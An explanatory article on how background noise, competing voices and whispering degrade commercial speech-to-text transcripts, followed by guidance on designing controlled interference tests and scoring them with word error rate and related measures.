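# Everyday noise and altered voices as interference with speech-to-text services

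## How transcription services work and what everyday interference is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. Most people use it through a commercial transcription service, which takes in audio and returns a transcript. Examples include captions on a video call, dictation on a phone and meeting summaries sent by email. Such a service is built around a recognition model but also does a good deal of other processing, and words can be lost at any stage.

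Everyday interference is any sound or manner of speaking that makes a transcript worse and that a person can produce without technical knowledge. Examples include a conversation at the next table, music, tapping, whispering and putting on a voice. These affect different stages of the processing, which is easiest to see by following one sentence through them. Suppose someone in a meeting says "Move the Leeds delivery to the seventh" while a phone on the table records.

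### From the room to a digital signal

A speaker's voice weakens as it crosses the room and bounces off the walls and the table. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that a microphone therefore always picks up a mixture rather than the original voice alone. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, adding a little random noise. An amplifier boosts the voltage, and a converter measures it thousands of times a second and rounds each measurement to a number.

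Each of those numbers is the sum of the voice and every other sound in the room at that instant, and later stages can only estimate which part was voice. A hard knock beside the phone can also push the voltage past the largest value the converter can store. The peaks are then recorded as flat, and the detail of the voice in them is permanently lost.

The choice of microphone affects how much background noise is recorded. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for recording interviews in schools, recommends a directional microphone, partly because it picks up fewer bystanders, and less clearly. A recorder in the middle of a conference table has to pick up speech from every seat, so it also picks up the noise from every seat.

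Masking occurs when one sound covers another so that the second can no longer be made out. For example, a burst of noise can easily mask the "s" of "seventh", which is a short, weak hiss. The remaining sound, something like "-eventh", fits "eleventh" about as well as "seventh".

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The usual measure of how badly a voice is outgunned is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the interfering sound, in decibels:

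SNR = 10 × log10(speech power ÷ interference power)

If the voice and the chatter reach the phone with equal power, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the SNR is 0 dB. If the voice arrives with ten times the power of the chatter, the SNR is 10 dB. A negative SNR means the interference is stronger than the voice. Even when the noise stays the same, the SNR falls as the speaker moves away from the microphone. In open air, a voice loses about 6 dB each time its distance from the microphone doubles, so a speaker who leans back from half a metre to a metre lowers the SNR from 10 dB to about 4 dB. Indoors, reflections make the drop smaller.

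SNR has two weaknesses that matter for everyday sounds. First, it is normally averaged over a whole recording, which can hide short noises. If ten seconds of speech contain a 50-millisecond tap with ten times the power of the voice, the SNR is −10 dB during the tap but about 13 dB on average. That average sounds harmless, even though the tap has drowned out a consonant. Second, SNR measures only how powerful the noise is, not what kind of sound it is. *Read My Lips* (2026), a paper on combining lip reading with audio, notes that different recordings of babble (several people talking at once) can mask speech to different degrees at the same SNR.

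### Noise suppression and voice activity detection

Many services filter the audio first. OpenAI's reference for its Realtime interface describes a noise-reduction step before speech detection and the model, with one setting for close microphones such as headsets and another for laptops and conference rooms. The filter can help both later stages, but it can also remove speech along with the noise. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech recognition, offers two hypotheses for why recognisers sometimes do worse on cleaned audio than on the raw recording. The filter may remove fine detail that the model was using, or it may leave smears and breaks that people barely notice but that are absent from the natural speech used in training.

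Whispers are hard for any filter to separate from background noise. The vocal folds do not vibrate in a whisper, so the microphone picks up quiet breath noise shaped by the mouth. *NasoVoce* (2026), which presents a nose-mounted microphone for quiet speech, treats separating whispers from outside noise as an unsolved problem for standard signal processing.

The voice activity detector (VAD) comes next. It decides which stretches of audio contain speech and may discard the rest. It typically scores each short window of sound and compares the score with a threshold. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a study of live dictation, distinguishes two uses of a VAD. Some set-ups use it only to choose where to cut the recording, and all of the audio still reaches the model. Others discard whatever scores below the threshold, so the model cannot transcribe any speech the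 VAD misses. If the speaker drops to a murmur at the end of the example, the transcript may read "Move the Leeds delivery", a complete sentence with no sign that anything followed.

A lower threshold keeps more quiet speech but also lets more background chatter and noise reach the model. Live services must also detect when a speaker has finished, and a pause or a fading voice can make them stop too early and cut off the last words. Outsiders usually cannot tell which component of a commercial service lost a word, so Mansoor and colleagues distinguish words lost before the audio reaches the model from recognition errors only for the models they host themselves.

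### From sound to a spectrogram

Recognition models usually convert the raw stream of numbers into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how this is done for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open model. The audio is resampled to 16,000 measurements a second, and a 25-millisecond window is taken every 10 milliseconds and reduced to 80 energy values on a logarithmic scale. Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments, each of which becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

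The 80 bands follow the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception. A common formula, m = 2595 × log10(1 + f/700), converts a frequency f in hertz to m mels. The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only about 24. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where much of the energy of vowels lies, and wide at higher frequencies, where the hiss of an "s" lies.

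Different kinds of interference look different on this grid. The hum of a fan is a steady horizontal band. A tap is a thin vertical stripe, a few columns wide, that crosses most of the frequencies. Music appears as lines of notes and beats. A second voice is the hardest to pick out because it makes the same kinds of patterns as the first. When interfering energy dominates a cell, that cell contains little information about the speaker.

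### The recognition model and its expectations

Older recognisers did the next step in two parts. An acoustic model matched the audio to speech sounds or letters, and a language model then chose among the possible words based on how probable each sequence was. According to Chen and colleagues, the language model uses context to tell apart words that sound alike.

Whisper does both jobs in one network. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece. It draws each piece from a probability, p(next piece | text so far, audio), that depends on the audio and the text so far. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In training they sometimes gave it the transcript of the preceding segment, hoping it would learn to use the wider context to resolve unclear audio.

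That design helps a great deal in noise, but it also lets wrong words in unnoticed. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on speech systems, uses the line "Mary had a little ..." to show how context supplies a missing word, in this case correctly, with "lamb". But "Move the Leeds delivery to the ..." could end with any date in the month, so if noise covers the last word, the model may well write a plausible but wrong date, with nothing in the transcript to mark it as a guess.

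In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the audio of one word with silence or noise, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the model still writes the word. Sometimes it does, so a correct word in a transcript is weak evidence that its sound got through, and noise over a name or number may not keep it out of the transcript. People also fill in missing sounds, though a listener in the room can ask the speaker to repeat a word. In an experiment by Richard Warren, described in *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'* (2019), listeners did not notice that a cough had replaced part of a recorded word.

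When a recording contains very little speech, a transcription model can rely entirely on its expectations of what would be said. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) notes that blanking out parts of the audio forces the decoder to write from these expectations, sometimes by repeating a phrase over and over. Fluent text that corresponds to nothing spoken is called a hallucination. Hallucinations are easiest to identify in recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) observes. Whisper was trained with a special marker for segments without speech, but it does not always produce it. *HalluAudio* (2026) describes the same problem in several general-purpose models that accept audio, which return specific, well-formed sentences for clips with no intelligible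 speech.

A competing voice causes a different error, which can occur even when the model is working correctly. The model transcribes speech, including the colleague by the window saying "I'd cancel it". Unless the service separates the speakers, those words can appear in the middle of the sentence about Leeds, as if one person had said all of it. The transcript can also switch between the two voices as their relative loudness changes, losing parts of both. Training on large and varied collections of audio has made recent models more tolerant of background noise, as the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains, but this tolerance does not determine which speaker's words belong in the transcript.

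### Formatting the output

The last stage adds capitals and punctuation. It may also turn "the seventh" into "the 7th", which is called inverse text normalisation. Some services also offer to remove fillers, repeats and self-corrections. Whisper produces punctuated text directly, while other systems use separate components to add punctuation.

Interference rarely enters during formatting, but formatting hides earlier errors. Once punctuated, a misheard "the 11th" looks as reliable as the correct "the 7th". Meeting tools often then use a language model to summarise the transcript. If the model receives only the text, it cannot check the date against the audio, and the wrong date ends up in the action items.

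### Accident, intent and engineering

The same damaged transcript can come from three different situations. In the first, the interference is accidental, such as noise from a full café, air conditioning or a colleague typing during the call. In the second, someone wants the transcript to fail and uses whatever is at hand. They talk over the speaker, turn up the radio, drum on the table next to the phone or disguise their voice. They know nothing about the recogniser and normally never see its output, so they cannot tell whether the interference worked.

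Accidental and deliberate interference are acoustically the same, but a person who wants to interfere can pick the loudest moment, the closest position and the one word that matters. Measurements of ordinary office noise may therefore understate what such a person can do. Unlike accidental noise, deliberate interference is constrained by the need for people in the room to understand each other.

The third situation is adversarial audio, in which software computes a change to the sound intended to make a recogniser fail or output a chosen text. The change may be small enough that a listener doesn't notice it. Chen and colleagues call an attack "untargeted" if any wrong text will do and "targeted" if the attacker wants particular words. Drumming on a table can also produce wrong text, without any computation, but it gives no practical control over which words appear. In work on adversarial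 audio, the "noise" in SNR is the computed change, and a high SNR is presented as a strength because it suggests that the change is hard to notice. In a study of café noise, a high SNR just means that the recording is easy to transcribe.

The boundary between everyday interference and adversarial audio is less clear when someone without any skill plays a jamming track that an expert made. It makes sense to classify the sound by how it was made, so the track is adversarial audio no matter who plays it. Ultrasound and laser signals aimed at the microphone also fall outside everyday interference, since nobody can produce them by hand or voice.

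### Notetakers, captions and dictation

Unwanted transcription has become a practical worry in 2026 because of AI notetakers, which are applications or devices that record, transcribe and summarise conversations. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, lists the objections: confidential remarks become stored data, lawyers fear for attorney-client privilege, and some companies use the transcripts to train their models. A notetaker that joins a video call often appears in the participant list, where the host can remove it, but a personal device does not appear there.

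Those devices are now small. An article in the National Law Review describes recorders that clip to the back of a phone or fit in a pocket. They store conversations offline and upload them later, bypassing any controls an employer has placed on its own computers. The article adds that in most US states only one party to a conversation has to consent to recording it. Engadget's *How do AI note-taking earbuds work?* covers earbuds whose charging case doubles as a table microphone. Someone who suspects such a device might understandably start tapping a pen to interfere with it, but the Associated Press report suggests the simpler step of saying at the start that recording is not allowed.

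According to Engadget, these products usually send the recording to the cloud for transcription instead of transcribing it on the device. Even if tapping a pen spoils the transcript, the recording's owner can keep the audio and later run it through a better model or listen to it.

Other people need the transcript to be right. Mansoor and colleagues stress that when someone dictates a message, every error stays in it unless the user finds and corrects it. Abdullah and colleagues note that voice interfaces help elderly and visually impaired users a great deal. Some of these users will find it hard to proofread text on a screen. A deaf person following a meeting through captions cannot check the text against the sound, so a missing sentence looks the same as a pause.

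## Designing a fair interference test

An interference test compares transcripts of the same words with and without the interference. If the speaker, the sentence or the microphone also changes between the two recordings, nobody can tell how many of the extra errors the interference caused. Most of the design work therefore goes into keeping everything else the same.

### Speakers, text and the clean control

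A test with one voice can show that a sound can spoil a transcript, but it can't reliably show how often that happens, because services handle some voices better than others. If testers include several speakers in every condition, they can compare each speaker's results across conditions instead of comparing speakers with different accents.

The script should include words that context cannot supply, such as the date in "Move the Leeds delivery to the seventh". Stock phrases hide losses because the model can fill in the missing words. Famous texts have the same weakness. In EARS, a public collection of studio recordings, 107 speakers read the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research. Mansoor and colleagues used those recordings in their study of live dictation and warn that services may have been trained on the text, which could help them transcribe it even when the speaker whispers.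 *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of speech-enhancement software, excluded the passage when selecting 30 files from EARS for a listening test. Sentences written for the test avoid this problem.

The speakers then read the script in a quiet room, and these recordings become the control. Someone has to check them against the script, since people rarely read aloud exactly what is on the page. The reader in the Mansoor study departed from the script in 85 of 106 messages, adding, changing or leaving out 453 words in a script of 10,776. Unless the tester corrects the reference transcript to match the recordings, the reader's slips will be counted as the service's errors.

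Every service needs its own control score, usually a word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of how subtitle errors affect viewers, ran the same videos through seven products. On one video in a non-standard American accent, Adobe's product had a WER of 13% and Google Meet's had 39%. If both products scored 40% with a radio playing, the radio would have barely affected Google Meet's transcript but tripled the errors in Adobe's.

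An interference test needs a control because it measures how much performance drops. Some other studies don't need one. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) tested eight commercial services on people whose speech was affected by a motor disorder. They left out the typical speakers in the same collection because they wanted to know how usable the services were, not how large the drop was. They used only head-mounted microphone recordings so that changes in recording conditions would not be confused with differences in speech, and an interference test can do the same.

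### Choosing the interference and its level

"Café noise" can mean music, crockery or the people at the next table, and each may damage a transcript differently. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Hume AI, tests music and crowd or traffic noise behind a foreground speaker separately from conversations with competing talkers. It also fixes the test items and the scoring rule before anyone reviews the outputs, because a tester who decides afterwards which clips count can unintentionally drop the inconvenient ones. Mei and Choi (2026) propose using several scoring rules when more than one is defensible. For example, they score a hesitant sentence both with and without its fillers and repeats.

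Testing at one noise level is rarely enough to compare services, because they may all do well when the noise is low and all fail when it is high. Testing at several signal-to-noise ratios, say from 15 dB down to −5 dB in steps of 5 dB, shows where each service starts to lose words.

If the noise comes from a loudspeaker, the tester needs a sound meter. *DolphinAttack* (2017), an early study of ultrasonic commands, played office, café and street sounds at chosen levels and checked them with a small meter so that others could repeat the test. To get the signal-to-noise ratio, the tester also has to measure the speech at the same spot with the noise off.

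The same study shows why a test should use the same words in every condition. An Apple Watch recognised the short activation phrase more than 90% of the time in all three settings, while "Turn on airplane mode" failed more often as the noise rose. The longer command failed if the watch missed any one word. If the watch has a 0.9 probability of recognising each word in noise, independently of the others, it will recognise a four-word command only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A tester who used short phrases in quiet and long ones in noise would therefore exaggerate the effect of the noise.

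### Mixing speech and noise at a chosen SNR

The cheapest way to add interference is in software. The tester multiplies the noise recording by a gain g and adds it to the clean speech, sample by sample:

mixed = speech + g × noise

The power of a recording is the average of its squared samples, so multiplying the samples by g multiplies the power by g². If Ps is the power of the speech and Pn the power of the noise before scaling, the mix has an SNR of 10 × log10(Ps ÷ (g² × Pn)). Solving for g gives:

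g = sqrt(Ps / (Pn × 10^(SNR/10)))

Suppose Ps is 0.01, Pn is 0.04 and the tester wants an SNR of 5 dB. Then 10^(5/10) is about 3.162, and g = sqrt(0.01 / (0.04 × 3.162)) = sqrt(0.0791), or about 0.28. The scaled noise has a power of 0.0791 × 0.04, or about 0.00316, and 0.01 divided by that is about 3.16, which is 5 dB as intended. Without scaling, the noise would have four times the power of the speech, an SNR of about −6 dB. For the same two recordings, g is about 0.16 at 10 dB, 0.5 at 0 dB and 0.89 at −5 dB.

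The formula doesn't specify which part of the recording to measure. If half of a file is pauses, the average power over the whole file is half the power during speech, so a mix labelled 5 dB has an SNR of about 8 dB while the person is talking. Two testers who treat pauses differently can therefore publish the same label for conditions 3 dB apart. Testers can avoid this by measuring Ps only during speech and reporting that they did so.

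The sum of speech and noise can exceed the largest value the file can store, which flattens the peaks. Turning both down by the same factor prevents this and leaves the SNR unchanged. Also, if the tester cuts a new stretch of café noise for each service, one service may get a lull over "seventh" while another gets a burst of laughter. It is safer to save each mix once and send the same file to every service.

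### What a digital mix leaves out

A digital mix combines a clean, close recording of a voice with noise recorded somewhere else. In a real meeting, the voice also crosses a room, and that alone can cause transcription errors. Mansoor and colleagues used VOiCES, a collection of audiobook sentences played in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. With no background sound, moving from the original to the distant recording raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR, an open model, from 2.3% to 10.5%. The WER of ElevenLabs' service rose only from 2.8% to 4.6%. A ranking of services on digital mixes may therefore not hold in a conference room.

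Devices also use automatic gain control, which turns the recording level up for quiet sound and down for loud sound. If a knock on the table makes a phone lower its level and the level recovers slowly, the phone records the next few words too quietly as well. The app may then apply its own noise suppression. A file sent straight to a developer interface skips any processing by the phone and the app.

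Noise also changes how people speak. They raise their voices without deciding to, which is called the Lombard effect. In conference remarks reported by Cosmos magazine, Bożena Kostek of Gdańsk University of Technology warned that doctors dictating over hospital noise change their timbre and vowel length as well as their volume, and that transcription programs handle the result badly. The article gives no measurements. A louder voice improves the SNR, but the other changes may make the speech harder to recognise. Adding noise to speech recorded in a quiet room misses both effects. One remedy is to play the noise to people through closed headphones while they read aloud. They raise their voices, but the recording stays clean, so the tester can mix in noise as before.

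The other common method is to test over the air, with one loudspeaker playing the speech, another playing the interference and the actual device recording both. This restores the effects of the room and the microphone but not the Lombard effect, because the recorded speech does not get louder in response to the interference. It also adds some randomness. *Disappeared Command* (2022) tested engineered audio in an ordinary bedroom and kept the playback device, recorder, distance and volume fixed. Replaying the same file could still give different results, though most were very similar. Each file therefore needs to be played several times, and the report should give the spread of results.

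Results from digitally mixed audio do not transfer to audio played in a room, or the reverse. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) sent deliberately garbled commands to commercial recognisers both as uploaded files and through the air, and the commands succeeded less often through the air. This does not show that everyday noise also interferes less through the air. A garbled command must still be intelligible to the recogniser after crossing the room, whereas chatter only has to make other speech harder to recognise, and the room blurs that speech too. A digital mix may well understate the damage from everyday noise.

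A halfway method uses a virtual microphone, a program that other apps treat as an ordinary microphone. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which tests a tool for protecting speech from recognisers, played clips from a Bluetooth speaker to a laptop 50 cm away, altered the sound on the laptop and passed it to the calling software through a virtual microphone. A tester can also use one to feed a digital mix into a meeting app, so that the app's own processing acts on it.

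| Method | Room and distance | Device's microphone | App's own processing | Raised voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mix sent to a developer interface | No | No | No | Only if recorded that way |
| Digital mix through a virtual microphone | No | No | Yes | Only if recorded that way |
| Loudspeakers in a room | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the app records | Only if recorded that way |
| Live speaker in the noise | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the app records | Yes |

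The method in the last row is the most realistic but the hardest to control, because nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. A sensible plan is to test the full range of levels digitally and repeat a few in a room.

### Running the services and keeping a log

Live and uploaded audio are different tests because a live service has to commit to text as the audio arrives, while a service that receives a whole file can use everything in it. Mansoor and colleagues streamed their clips at the speed of speech, mostly in pieces of 32 milliseconds. They opened a new session for every clip, which keeps the text of one clip from influencing the next.

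The tester also has to decide what to do when no text comes back. Mansoor and colleagues waited up to 30 seconds and then counted the transcript as empty. That rule strongly affects the results for Google's Gemini service, which returned nothing for 67 of 100 clips with babble. Unanswered requests and misheard sentences need different fixes, so a fair tester counts them separately.

The log for each run should include the date, the product, the exact model name, the input method (app, upload or live interface), every setting and the unedited output. Settings can matter as much as mild noise. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe has a delay setting with no documented default, so Mansoor and colleagues tested it on both "minimal" and "low". On quiet English, the WER was 9.3% with "minimal" and 7.4% with "low". For general-purpose models, the prompt is also a setting. In Alsayegh and Masood's tests,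 adding an instruction to transcribe verbatim lowered GPT-4o's WER on severely affected speech from 60.1% to 52.9%.

Providers can change a hosted service at any time. If a tester runs all the quiet clips in one week and all the noisy ones in the next, an update in between will look like an effect of noise. Alternating quiet and noisy clips spreads any change across both conditions, and replaying some control clips at the end may reveal it. Mansoor and colleagues replayed 42 clips after a week. Gemini returned the same text, and Meta's WER was 16.5% in one run and 16.7% in the other.

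### A worked case: eleven systems in autumn 2026

The Mansoor study is a useful worked example because one part of it supports claims about interference and another part does not. It covers eleven systems, nine run by their providers and two open models that the researchers hosted, all tested between 1 October and 5 November 2026.

For the in-house part, one team member read 106 English messages aloud, 73 in quiet, 16 in a whisper and 17 near a running fan. Every system received the same audio, so systems can be compared fairly on the fan messages. Because each message was recorded in only one condition, the fan and quiet sets contain different words and can't be fairly compared with each other. The paper warns against this comparison and describes the "fan on" set as a second set of read messages, "not a test of noise".

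A reader who missed the warning could conclude from the scores that fan noise helps transcription, because every system did better with the fan on. Zoom's WER was 7.4% in quiet and 3.6% with the fan, and ElevenLabs' went from 12.8% to 5.8%. Presumably the messages recorded with the fan on were themselves easier to transcribe. Accent also differed between the conditions, since the speaker deliberately moved between several kinds of English. An accent classifier labelled 16 of the 17 fan messages as mostly South Asian English, against 9 of the 73 quiet ones.

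For about the same effort, the reader could have recorded 35 messages three times each. That would have left fewer messages for the main purpose, comparing systems in quiet, but it would have allowed comparisons between conditions. It would also have produced more whispered messages. There were only 16, so the 95% confidence interval for Zoom's whispered WER runs from 19% to 60%.

The two outside collections, EARS and VOiCES, keep the words the same across conditions. In EARS, each speaker reads the same passage normally and in a whisper. The VOiCES sample has 100 sentences by 100 speakers, each in four versions: the clean original, a distant microphone in quiet, the same microphone with babble, and the same microphone with a television on. The babble version should be compared with the distant microphone in quiet, because a comparison with the clean original would also include the effect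 of the room. Any figure from this paper for the effect of noise or whispering should come from these collections.

The team works at heylemon.ai, a company that makes dictation software, is developing its own recognition model and has commercial relationships with some of the providers it tested. The team reports no partnership with, or funding from, any tested provider, but the company could still gain from showing weaknesses in other firms' services. The team has released its code, in-house recordings and transcripts, so outsiders can rescore the results themselves.

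### Tests with untrained people

None of these studies asked people without technical training to spoil a commercial service's transcript with whatever they had at home. Searches of preprints, news and the open web in 2026 found no study that did, so how well ordinary people succeed appears to be unmeasured, although the searches did not cover medical journals.

The closest example is an informal blog post by a linguist, *Doing Terrible things to Speech Recognition Software* (2012). He read sentences designed to cause errors to Google Voice Search and two Nuance products. In a string of unrelated words about hamburgers and a sultan's flamingo, Google transcribed "under a sultan's" as "and result in". He also slurred "Don't you want to go to the park?" until Google transcribed it as "which wanna come apart". He added no noise, was the only speaker, and chose his sentences using professional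 knowledge of how recognisers predict words. The products are also fourteen years old. The post does show that wording and slurring alone can damage a transcript, which is another reason to keep both constant when testing the effect of noise.

A direct study would not be hard to run. A loudspeaker at a table could play the same scripted conversation to every participant while a phone records it. Participants could interfere for a few minutes with their voices, a radio or a pen. A second person at the table would answer questions about the conversation, to check that people could still follow it. Participants should not see the transcript while they work.

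## Aligning transcripts and counting word errors

Scoring programs first align a service's output with the reference transcript, pairing their words in the way that needs the fewest edits, and then count the errors. This word alignment is necessary because, in a position-by-position comparison, one missing word would shift every later word out of place.

### Finding the alignment with the fewest edits

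Most of the examples below use this pair:

Reference: "please send the signed contract to Maria before Friday noon"

Output: "please send the sign contract Maria before a Friday noon"

Three kinds of edit can turn the reference into the output. A substitution replaces a word, a deletion removes one and an insertion adds one. Each edit costs 1, and a word that matches costs nothing. The program finds the cheapest set of edits by solving shorter versions of the problem first. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. It is the smallest of three values:

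- d(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes reference word i
- d(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts output word j
- d(i−1, j−1) + c, which pairs the two words, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ

The starting values are d(i, 0) = i, since turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, and d(0, j) = j, since building j words from nothing takes j insertions. Here is the full grid for the middle of the sentence, with reference words down the side and output words across the top:

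| | (nothing) | contract | Maria | before | a | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| contract | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| to | 2 | **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maria | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| before | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** | **2** | 3 |
| Friday | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

For the cell where "Maria" meets "Maria", coming from above gives 1 + 1 = 2, coming from the left gives 2 + 1 = 3, and coming diagonally gives 1 + 0 = 1 because the words match, so the cell holds 1. The bottom right cell holds the total for the whole stretch, 2 edits. To identify those edits, the program traces a path from that cell back to the top left, at each step moving to a neighbour that could have produced the current value. The bold cells mark this path. Its one vertical step is the deletion of "to", and its one horizontal step is the insertion of "a". A position-by-position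 comparison would have counted three errors and marked "Maria" and "before" as wrong.

Sometimes two alignments tie for the fewest errors. If a service writes "Mario" for "to Maria", the program can pair "Mario" with "Maria" and count "to" as deleted, or pair "Mario" with "to" and count "Maria" as deleted. Both alignments have two errors, but their lists of deleted words differ. A tester who wants such a list should use the same program and tie-breaking rule for every condition.

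### Word error rate

With S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions against a reference of N words, the word error rate (WER) is:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

The example has one substitution ("sign" for "signed"), one deletion (the missing "to") and one insertion (the extra "a") over ten words, so its WER is 30%. The output still contains eight of the ten words correctly. Subtracting the WER from 100% gives only 70%, because the extra "a" counts as an error even though it doesn't remove any of the original words.

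An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, since all N words are deletions. The number of insertions has no limit, so WER can exceed 100%. Suppose the service transcribes the ten-word sentence about the contract perfectly, then adds twelve words from the next table, "and then we all went down to the beach for the afternoon". The twelve insertions give a WER of 120%, even though the transcript reveals everything the speaker said. In Mansoor and colleagues' 2026 dictation tests, Zoom's service, which has no option for Urdu, had a WER of 102.5% because it wrote 19 of 20 Urdu clips in Latin letters. Someone used to reading Urdu in Latin letters might still have followed parts of the output.

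An empty transcript counts as a 100% word error rate (WER), so a few of them can dominate an average. In *A Speech Test Set of Practice Business Presentations with Additional Relevant Texts*, Macháček, Kratochvíl and colleagues (2019) recorded 39 short talks by students at a noisy trade fair, with live music and announcements in the background. Google's service had a mean WER of 89.3% and a median of 100%, so it returned no text for at least half of the recordings. On the recordings for which all three tested systems returned text, Google's mean fell to 73.6%. The service has changed since 2019, but the scoring problem remains. In the babble test by Mansoor and colleagues, Gemini's WER was 81.7% with unanswered clips counted as empty and 40.3% on the clips it answered. The lower figure may understate the service's errors if the clips it answered were also the easier ones, so a report should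 give both figures.

Testers also have to choose how to combine results from different clips. Suppose a service gets both words of a two-word clip wrong and makes no errors in an 18-word clip. Pooling the words gives 2 errors in 20, or 10%. Averaging the two clips' error rates, 100% and 0%, gives 50%. Mansoor and colleagues pool the words, which stops very short clips from counting as much as long ones. Macháček and colleagues average over recordings, which suits questions such as how accurately a service transcribes a typical talk.

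### What equal scores can hide

Suppose another service writes "please send the signed contract to Maria", leaving out "before Friday noon". That is three deletions over ten words, so its WER is also 30%. This transcript reads better than the first one, but it omits the deadline. The table compares both outputs with the one that picked up the conversation at a neighboring table and with an empty transcript. The key words are "contract", "Maria", "Friday" and "noon".

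| Output | WER | Character error rate | Match error rate | Word information lost | Key words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sign" for "signed", no "to", extra "a" | 30% | 12% | 27% | 36% | 4 of 4 |
| Stops after "Maria" | 30% | 32% | 30% | 30% | 2 of 4 |
| All ten words plus twelve from the next table | 120% | 97% | 55% | 55% | 4 of 4 |
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

The character error rate (CER) applies the same alignment to letters and spaces instead of words. The reference has 59 characters, and turning it into the first output takes seven edits (two for "ed", three for "to" and its space, two for "a" and its space), so the CER is 12%. CER is useful when many of the wrong words are only slightly wrong, because "sign" for "signed" counts as two character errors rather than a whole wrong word.

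CER also seems to match readers' preferences better than WER. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed 119 people a reference with two machine transcripts and asked which transcript kept the meaning better, read more fluently and was easier to understand. In the 48% of the 1,000 comparisons where annotators agreed unanimously, the preferred transcript had the lower WER 75% of the time and the lower CER 86% of the time. The best of the meaning-based measures, which compare sentences as vectors produced by a language model, scored slightly higher than CER, but the difference could be due to chance. The speech was clean audiobook reading, and the four systems had WERs between 3% and 8%, so the study did not test whether CER still matches preferences better than WER when noise has wiped out half of a sentence.

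Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) are more critical of CER in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, where they list it with WER among measures that correlate poorly with human perception. Bañeras-Roux worked on both papers. The two views are compatible if CER is a poor measure but still better than WER. CER has an obvious weakness for measuring interference, though, because a few wrong characters can change the meaning of a sentence. If "Move the Leeds delivery to the seventh" is transcribed with "eleventh" instead of "seventh", the lorry goes out on the wrong day, but the error is only two character edits, a CER of 5%.

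Match error rate divides the errors by the errors plus the matched words. For the first output, that is 3 ÷ (3 + 8), or 27%. It cannot exceed 100%, which helps when one kind of interference adds many words and another removes them. The abbreviation "MER" is ambiguous. Mansoor and colleagues use it for a mixed error rate that counts Chinese characters and Latin words together, and Sharma and colleagues mention a "meaning error rate" with the same initials.

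Word information lost is 1 minus the product of the share of reference words that matched and the share of output words that matched. For the first output this is 1 − (8/10 × 8/10), or 36%. The measure penalises both missing and added words, so a service cannot improve its score by writing down every sound as a word. However, it counts all words equally, and in the table the output that lost the deadline scores slightly better than the one that kept it.

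Counting recovered key words deals with that directly and is often the most useful measure of interference. Someone tapping a pen to protect a conversation and someone relying on captions both care whether the name and the date came through. The tester should choose the key words before seeing any output, because adding "signed" afterwards would change the first row to 4 of 5. *OpenWER* (2026), a scoring tool, uses the alignment to report accuracy on nouns and proper names separately. *Stringalign* (2026) gives two figures for any chosen word: how often the output contains it where it should, and how often an appearance in the output is false. The second figure matters because a model that outputs "Maria" for every muffled name would recover every "Maria" in the test, along with some that nobody said.

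Errors on names barely change overall WER. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Deepgram wrote 81.4% of name words correctly and 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so that gap added about 0.2 percentage points to its WER. WER also doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong word. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives an example in which "Patricia" and "playing" are two possible outputs for the same spoken word. Each counts as one substitution, though only "Patricia" belongs to the right grammatical category. One variant of WER, listed in *WER is Unaware* (2025), a study of medical conversations, adds weights so that errors on important words count more, but testers who choose different weights will get scores they can't compare.

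Runs of missing words are worth counting separately. Mansoor and colleagues record every stretch of five or more missing words and every transcript that is missing the last three or more words of a message. On whispered messages, AssemblyAI's newer model had a lower WER than Zoom's service (30.5% versus 34.7%), but it cut off the end of four of the 16 messages, while Zoom's cut off none. WER alone would not have shown this difference, though with so few messages it could be luck.

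### Numbers, capitals and punctuation

Before aligning two texts, most programs convert both to lowercase and remove punctuation so that "Friday" and "friday," match. If the reference has "7" and the service writes "seven", whether that counts as an error depends on what the tester is measuring. A person dictating an invoice may want the digit. An interference test measures whether the service recognized the spoken word, so "7" and "seven" should count as the same word.

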